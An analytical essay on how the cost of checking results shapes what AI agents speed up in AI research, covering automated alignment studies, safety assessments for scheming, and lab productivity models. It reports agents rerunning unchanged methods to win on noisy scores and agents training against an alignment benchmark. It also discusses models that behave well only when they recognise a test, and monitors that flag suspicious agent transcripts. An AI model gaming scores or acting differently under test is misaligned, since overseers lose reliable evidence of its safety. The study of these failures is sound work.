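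Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw its score, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. For three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. This suggests that some researchers would have changed their method after a single trial, and a fairer test would let them do so.

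As with Wen and colleagues' result, confirming the winning method takes little compute. About 150 half-hour runs take about 75 GPU-hours, while retraining the winning method with three seeds takes 1.5 GPU-hours, or 2% as much, plus the time to run the benchmarks. Checking takes this little compute because it relies on benchmarks that people had to choose and validate first.

Both teams have released their code, so outsiders can repeat the experiments, but neither reports that an outside group has done so. Both studies came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. The search for cheating was also partly circular, because Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, checked the behaviour that a monitor flagged as suspicious. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent had rerun an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The true number could be higher, since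 a model may overlook the same problems in its copies' work as in its own.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But here the agents had used Petri as their target, so it was no longer an independent test. The two scores may be close because the models behave similarly, or partly because the agents had learned which behavior scores well on Petri.

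Anthropic's blog post on the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and claimed that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The paper has a different title, drops "reliably" and "objective", and limits its claim to well-characterised failures. This wording is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and language models grade some of them.

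### When the score isn't the goal

A benchmark for deception measures how often a model gives false answers to a certain set of questions. Developers want to know whether the model will deceive people in situations they haven't thought of. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, every replication of the benchmark will confirm the same reassuring score without showing how the model behaves outside tests.

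In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine what happens when AI agents do the research that developers need to decide whether to deploy an AI system. They focus on the overall safety assessment developers would use to make that decision, which estimates the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal).

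Bowkis and colleagues contrast crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture even though nobody can write down exactly what makes the picture show one. In other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, and they argue that a safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks.

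Some alignment research relies on stand-in measures because researchers can't observe what a powerful system would do with a real opportunity to cause harm. They instead study the system's honesty in tests, its internal workings, or weaker models that they have deliberately made to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far the findings apply to the powerful system.

It is also hard to combine evidence from studies that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose developers start with a 20% suspicion that a system is scheming, and they run ten tests. An honest system always passes each test, while a scheming system has a 50% chance of passing. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose all ten tests rely on one theory of how such systems behave, with a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that lets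 a scheming system pass every test. The probability of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Ninety more tests based on the same theory would lower it only to 2.4%. Developers who treated the hundred tests as independent would be badly overconfident, even if every test replicated perfectly.

These problems can arise without sabotage by an AI agent. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to reviewers. When reviewers notice a type of mistake, training tends to remove it, so the mistakes that survive are mostly ones reviewers don't notice. A later review by similar people will find little wrong, whether or not the research is sound. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py` where the model under test can see it, so the model can tell it is being tested.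 Copies of one agent can repeat the same mistake across hundreds of studies, more than anyone has time to read closely.

Human research also contains undetected errors, and science usually corrects them eventually. Physicists believed for much of the 19th century that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment before it causes harm, because the first clear sign of the mistake could be the harm done by a system approved on the basis of that assessment.

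Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often such errors would occur, and they grant that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument also raises a problem for Carlsmith's plan. Testing debate on questions with known answers shows that it works on those questions, but someone still has to judge whether it will work on a safety assessment, where nobody knows the answer. They add that existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. Carlsmith could reply that agents only need to match the best human researchers, and that evidence from a wide range of questions is better than none. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes how much doubt remains.

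### Can experiments do without judgement?

Some readers of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science already depends on the conceptual judgement he sets apart. One gave an example from neuroscience, where published figures for how quickly brain cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals differ about tenfold. Repeating the experiments would only reproduce both figures. The reader attributed the difference to a false assumption behind one of the measurements. Somebody has to suspect that a study didn't measure what it was meant to measure, and that suspicion doesn't come from the data.

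Carlsmith agreed that scientists need such thoughts, but replied that his division concerns how people check an idea after someone has had it, and that further experiments could probably test this one. The critic answered that a person can usually verify an AI system's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but can't verify a claim that it has overlooked nothing without redoing the thinking.

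The personas paper that David Africa reviewed for Kirgis and colleagues is a good test of this dispute. An experiment could settle Africa's objection to the word counts, as Carlsmith would expect. But nothing in the agent's data suggested this objection, and the numbers would have looked fine without an expert reviewer. Carlsmith's division therefore works better for individual claims than for whole projects, because a project can consist entirely of experiments and still depend on a judgement that nobody has tested.

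Another reader thought the three categories distracted from a simple scale from easy to hard to verify. Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what matters in the end, but he wanted to explain where it comes from, and he regards experiments and formal proofs as two of its main sources.

### Are AI capabilities easier to automate?

If ease of checking determines what AI can automate, research that makes AI systems more capable may speed up before research that makes them safe. Bowkis and colleagues note that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want directly, so they can train a model, test it and try again. Their mistakes also do less harm, because a failed training run wastes money, while a mistaken safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use. When a reader suggested that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, Carlsmith agreed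 that this was very possible.

Individual tasks don't fit this pattern well. Retraining one of Chen and colleagues' methods takes half an hour on one GPU, while the optimizer check described earlier takes about 8,000 GPU-hours. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need less compute than capabilities experiments. The agents in both Anthropic studies also progressed quickly, which suggests they work as readily on a safety score as on a training-speed record. Capabilities tests will get slower too, since testing whether a system can do a month's work may take much of a month.

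The argument is stronger for the question each field ultimately has to answer. To find out whether Muon will help its next large model, a developer can train the model with and without it. This is extremely expensive, but it measures nearly what the developer cares about. Measurement at production scale also showed immediately that Wen and colleagues' method didn't transfer. The developer can't pay for a similar test to show that a very capable system isn't scheming. In the terms used earlier, *v* is more than just large here, because a checker may be unable to reach the stated confidence whatever resources it uses.

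Chen and colleagues think alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, even for faults that researchers can measure. Some faults may appear only when an agent works on its own for days, so each experiment would take days instead of half an hour. New or rare faults have no benchmark until somebody notices them.

AI agents will therefore probably speed up the repair of known faults well before they speed up deciding whether a new system is safe to use. A developer whose agents produce new systems faster will have to either delay their release until people finish assessing them or release them on weaker evidence, much as the software firm merged more code with less human review.

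## How the differences shape what automation speeds up

A laboratory that trains AI models does nearly all of these kinds of research at once, and they depend on one another. A new training method needs code, the code runs on kernels, and somebody has to compare the method with a baseline before it goes into the next model. How much the whole laboratory speeds up when results become easier to produce depends on its mix of work, and on whether more of one kind of result can make up for less of another.

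### One laboratory, four kinds of work

The laboratory in this table is invented. Its first three checking ratios are in line with earlier estimates. The ratio for new methods is a guess, set higher than the estimates for replicating a paper because the checker must also find out whether the idea is new and whether it works for the stated reason.

| | Share of effort | Checking ratio | Ceiling | Checking, per 100 units of total effort |
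|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | 30% | 0.05 | 21 | 1.4 |
| Tested code | 30% | 0.2 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons and ablations | 25% | 1 | 2 | 12.5 |
| New methods | 15% | 2 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 28.9 |

If generation took no effort and the laboratory still needed the four kinds of result in the same proportions, output that used to take 100 units of effort would take 28.9. The same total effort would then produce about 3.5 times as much. If generation instead took a tenth of the effort it does now, its share would fall from 71.1 units to 7.1, and the same total effort would produce about 2.8 times as much.

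In general, if each kind of work takes a share *w* of the effort and has a ceiling *L*, free generation multiplies output by

1 / (sum of *w*/*L* over all kinds of work).

The average of the four ceilings, weighted by effort, would be 8.8. That is far too high, because a laboratory with only 1.5 times as many new methods has little use for 21 times as many kernels.

If generation took no effort, comparisons and new methods would take 78% of the remaining effort, up from 40%. Eliminating the effort of checking kernels as well would raise the overall gain only from 3.5 to 3.6, while halving the effort of checking comparisons and ablations would raise it to 4.4. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts a similar shift inside the company, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Anthropic has called its code review backlog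 a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Doing more of what is easy to check

Real laboratories can change their mix of work. If this laboratory kept dividing its effort as before, eliminating the effort of generation would give it 21 times as many kernels, 6 times as much tested code, twice as many comparisons and 1.5 times as many new methods. The value of this extra output depends on how well one kind of result substitutes for another.

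Economists often assume partial substitution, in which total output is the product of the separate outputs, each raised to the power of its share. The gain is then

21^0.3 × 6^0.3 × 2^0.25 × 1.5^0.15 ≈ 5.4.

Under this assumption, the laboratory does best by keeping its original division of effort. If results were interchangeable, it would do best by producing only kernels.

| Substitution between kinds of result | Generation 10 times cheaper | Free generation | Effort on comparisons and new methods, with free generation |
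|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Partial | 3.3 | 5.4 | 40% |
| Complete | 7 | 21 | 0% |

Complete substitution is unrealistic, since no number of fast kernels can show whether a new optimizer works. Even the middle row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each doubling of the number of kernels adds the same percentage to output. After the first few improvements, engineers would be working on operations that take up hardly any of the training time.

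Laboratories can move resources quickly. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. This suggests that compute rarely sits idle when one use of it becomes harder, but it doesn't show that researchers would move as easily between kinds of research, because this move was between models.

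A shift towards easily checked work can also make progress look faster than it is. A laboratory that counted its results would report a large increase even if most of them were minor kernels. Catalini, Hui and Wu describe a related danger for the whole economy. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), they expect cheap AI to tempt firms into using agents that do well on visible measures, such as speed and volume, without proper human checks. The result would be what Catalini calls a "hollow economy", in which measured output rises much faster than its usefulness.

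### When AI improves only one part

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how uneven help from AI would affect AI progress. They define algorithmic efficiency, *A*, so that doubling it halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems may find further improvements faster. If this loop is strong enough, progress speeds up even with no increase in researchers or compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

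In one version of their model, training needs two processes, and AI can improve only the second. The compute costs of the two add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Suppose the second process takes 80 of every 100 units of compute. Making it ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 28, and reducing its compute to zero cuts the total to 20. Improving the second process therefore can't raise *A* more than fivefold, however good AI becomes at it. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the compute a model needs.

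Within that limit, progress can still speed up for a while. At first, a 1% improvement in *A*₂ raises *A* by 0.8%, because the second process accounts for a share *s* = 0.8 of the compute. As *A*₂ improves, *s* falls, so each further improvement does less to make AI more capable. For this case, their condition for growth in *A* to keep accelerating works out as

*a* + *bs* − (1 − *s*) > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in *A*₂ directly raises the rate at which researchers improve *A*₂, and *b* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in *A* raises that rate through more capable AI. With illustrative values of 0.3 for *a* and 3 for *b*, growth accelerates until *s* has fallen to about 0.43, when *A* is 2.9 times its starting value. Growth then slows as *A* approaches its limit of 5.

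A spurt like this can also end because the thing AI is improving has a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. The kernel ceiling of 21 in the earlier example limits how many checked kernels the laboratory can produce, not how much faster each one can get.

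Both tasks are easy to check, but agents sped up Anthropic's training code much more than the speedrun record, again because the training code had more room for improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where verification costs little. Their examples are making trained models cheaper to run and getting better performance out of them, in contrast to improving a model's architecture, or basic design. A developer can check the first two kinds of improvement on a finished model, but checking a new architecture requires training models with it and seeing whether the gain persists at scale. Their argument is from first principles, and they say it would be useful to document which types of algorithm AI actually improves most. They also ask AI companies to publish what share of technical advances AI produces and how R&D spending divides between people, experiments and running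 AI systems.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate for AI progress as a whole. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

One calculation of how close the industry is to the threshold uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Spreading the fourfold gain over those 16 points gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

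They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineering is also only part of research, so the gain for research as a whole should be smaller. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the benefit per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

An acceleration might be confined to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research, so a system could keep getting better at improving algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. They think such an acceleration would plausibly extend to other easily verified work, including much of mathematics and programming.

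They admit that such a clean division is a strong simplification. For instance, an AI system trying only to score well on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

### More ideas and cheaper checks

The laboratory example held checking costs fixed. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, sketches a simple model of why lowering those costs becomes more valuable as AI produces more ideas. A researcher has *n* ideas of unknown value and can learn the value of any one of them at a cost *c*. The best strategy is to check ideas one at a time and stop at the first worth at least σ, the value at which the expected gain from one more check equals *c*. If no idea reaches σ, the researcher takes the best one.

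The expected value of this search, after subtracting the cost of the checks, is

*V* = ∫₀^σ (1 − *F*(*t*)ⁿ) d*t*,

where *F*(*t*) is the probability that an idea is worth less than *t*. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ is 1 − √(2*c*) and the integral comes to σ − σⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1). For an expensive check and a cheap one, this gives:

| Cost of a check | 1 idea | 10 ideas | 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
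| 0.125 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

When each check takes a lot of resources, the researcher settles for the first idea worth at least 0.5. Finding one takes two checks on average, and the researcher almost never checks a tenth idea, so ninety more ideas would add almost nothing. When checks take few resources, the researcher can keep checking until an idea is worth at least 0.9. Going from one idea to ten then adds about 0.38, compared with about 0.13 when checks take a lot of resources.

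The laboratory example shows the same effect. Halving the cost of checking comparisons and ablations raises total output by 7% before AI makes generation cheaper, and by 28% once generation is free.

Cunningham calls his models very hasty, and this one assumes that every check reveals an idea's true value. The AI reviewers described earlier miss many errors, so a researcher who uses them to check a hundred ideas may pick one that only looks good. But the model does show where better checking by AI would be worth most, and Cunningham expects large benefits in fields where verification is expensive today, such as judging whether an academic paper is good. If he is right, the ratios for comparisons and new methods could fall further than those for kernels, which are already close to zero.

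Catalini and his co-authors are less optimistic about AI checking AI. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, they warn that two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. They also expect a shortage of people who can check, because experts learn to recognise bad work partly by doing junior work, which firms are handing to AI. MIT Sloan's summary adds that AI could also train experts faster, so the shortage isn't inevitable.

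People already examine only a tiny part of what agents do. Raj says in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents are running at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of these reach a person. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour rather than faulty research, but checking the research would compete for the same people's time.

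### Does AI help most where checking is cheap?

Murray says that companies have so far mostly adopted AI where people can check its output quickly, and gives summarising text, generating images and writing code as examples. Summarising is a doubtful example, since checking a summary properly means reading the original. Testing the prediction well would require data on many tasks within one organisation, some easy to check and some hard.

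Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents its R&D Automation Index as a way for the public to see how much of AI research AI itself performs. The index runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works fully autonomously). At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

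IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, including 378 of the most detailed kind. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

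Anthropic's model therefore rated its own contribution. Even if the ratings are accurate, a small improvement in Claude could have moved many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once, which would make the rise look larger than the change in daily work. The levels also don't measure how long the supervisor spends checking, so two tasks at level 4 could have checking ratios of 0.05 and 2.

The headline figures combine all kinds of work, so they can't show whether Claude leads more often where checking takes little effort. Answering that would require the rating for each of the 378 detailed categories and an estimate of the effort needed to check a typical result in each.

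Outsiders have had some access to better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

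OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. When agents need this help, producing results still takes researchers' time, so the speedup is well below the maximum possible if it took none.

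The classifier left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is a sensible way to measure success, but it removes many of the tasks that are hardest to check. If agents often produced convincing but wrong analyses that nobody could easily judge, those errors wouldn't show up in these figures.

OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produced into phases of AI research, using a list of tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. In January, most of the text was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This fits the prediction, because researchers can usually tell straight away whether technical help has worked, whereas a bad research plan may take months to fail. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, since a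 decision to drop a project takes one sentence and a new data loader takes hundreds of lines.

Anthropic's interviews with 53 of its engineers and researchers give more direct evidence. The interviewees often gave Claude tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes or boring, according to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. Anthropic notes that some employees worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's work, which would make checking harder over time.

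*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's programming tool. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This may be because experts can check a large piece of work as easily as beginners check a small one, or because they write better instructions.

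### Other explanations

The internet contains an enormous amount of code for language models to learn from, and this, rather than ease of checking, may be why AI is so useful for code. The two explanations are hard to separate, because programmers often publish tests along with their code, and developers can use those tests to train models further. By Wei's argument, ease of checking is one reason AI systems became good at programming.

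Tasks to which only one of the explanations applies are more informative. Models have read a huge number of machine learning papers, yet the original authors rejected both papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. There is presumably much less public code for NVIDIA's newest chips than for older ones, but agents with a fast and accurate test wrote kernels for the new chips that topped the leaderboards. Both cases suggest that fast, accurate checks matter more than the amount of training data, though the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, writing a good paper takes many skills, and a failure in any of them can ruin the paper.

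Other evidence fits the prediction less well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' own tests show that on optimisation problems, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but that models rarely solve complex debugging problems, even though it is usually easy to check whether a bug is gone. Being easy to check therefore isn't enough to make a task easy for AI. They also report that Anthropic compared people's decisions about AI research with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. AI seems to be improving at research decisions even though they are among the hardest things to check.

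The tasks that Anthropic's staff delegated were often boring or unimportant as well as easy to check, and any of these could have been the main reason for delegating them. Researchers might also keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or because they are responsible for the outcome.

The split between safety and other research also doesn't show a simple bias towards work that is easier to check. In one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the compute used for the AI-driven part, according to Raj. If agents were drifting towards capabilities research because it is easier to check, safety's share should be lower in the AI-driven part than overall. But one week is a short sample, and compute is an imperfect measure of safety research because much of that research needs little compute.

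An experiment could separate these explanations better than usage records can. A laboratory could choose a set of recurring tasks that have no good automatic test, build tests for a random half of them, and measure how much more work AI then completes on each half. The amount of training data, the stakes and the tedium would be about the same in both halves, so a large difference would have to come from the tests. The laboratory would need to judge results in the untested half by a slower method, such as expert review. Otherwise it would count success only where success is easy to see, which is the flaw in OpenAI's figures.
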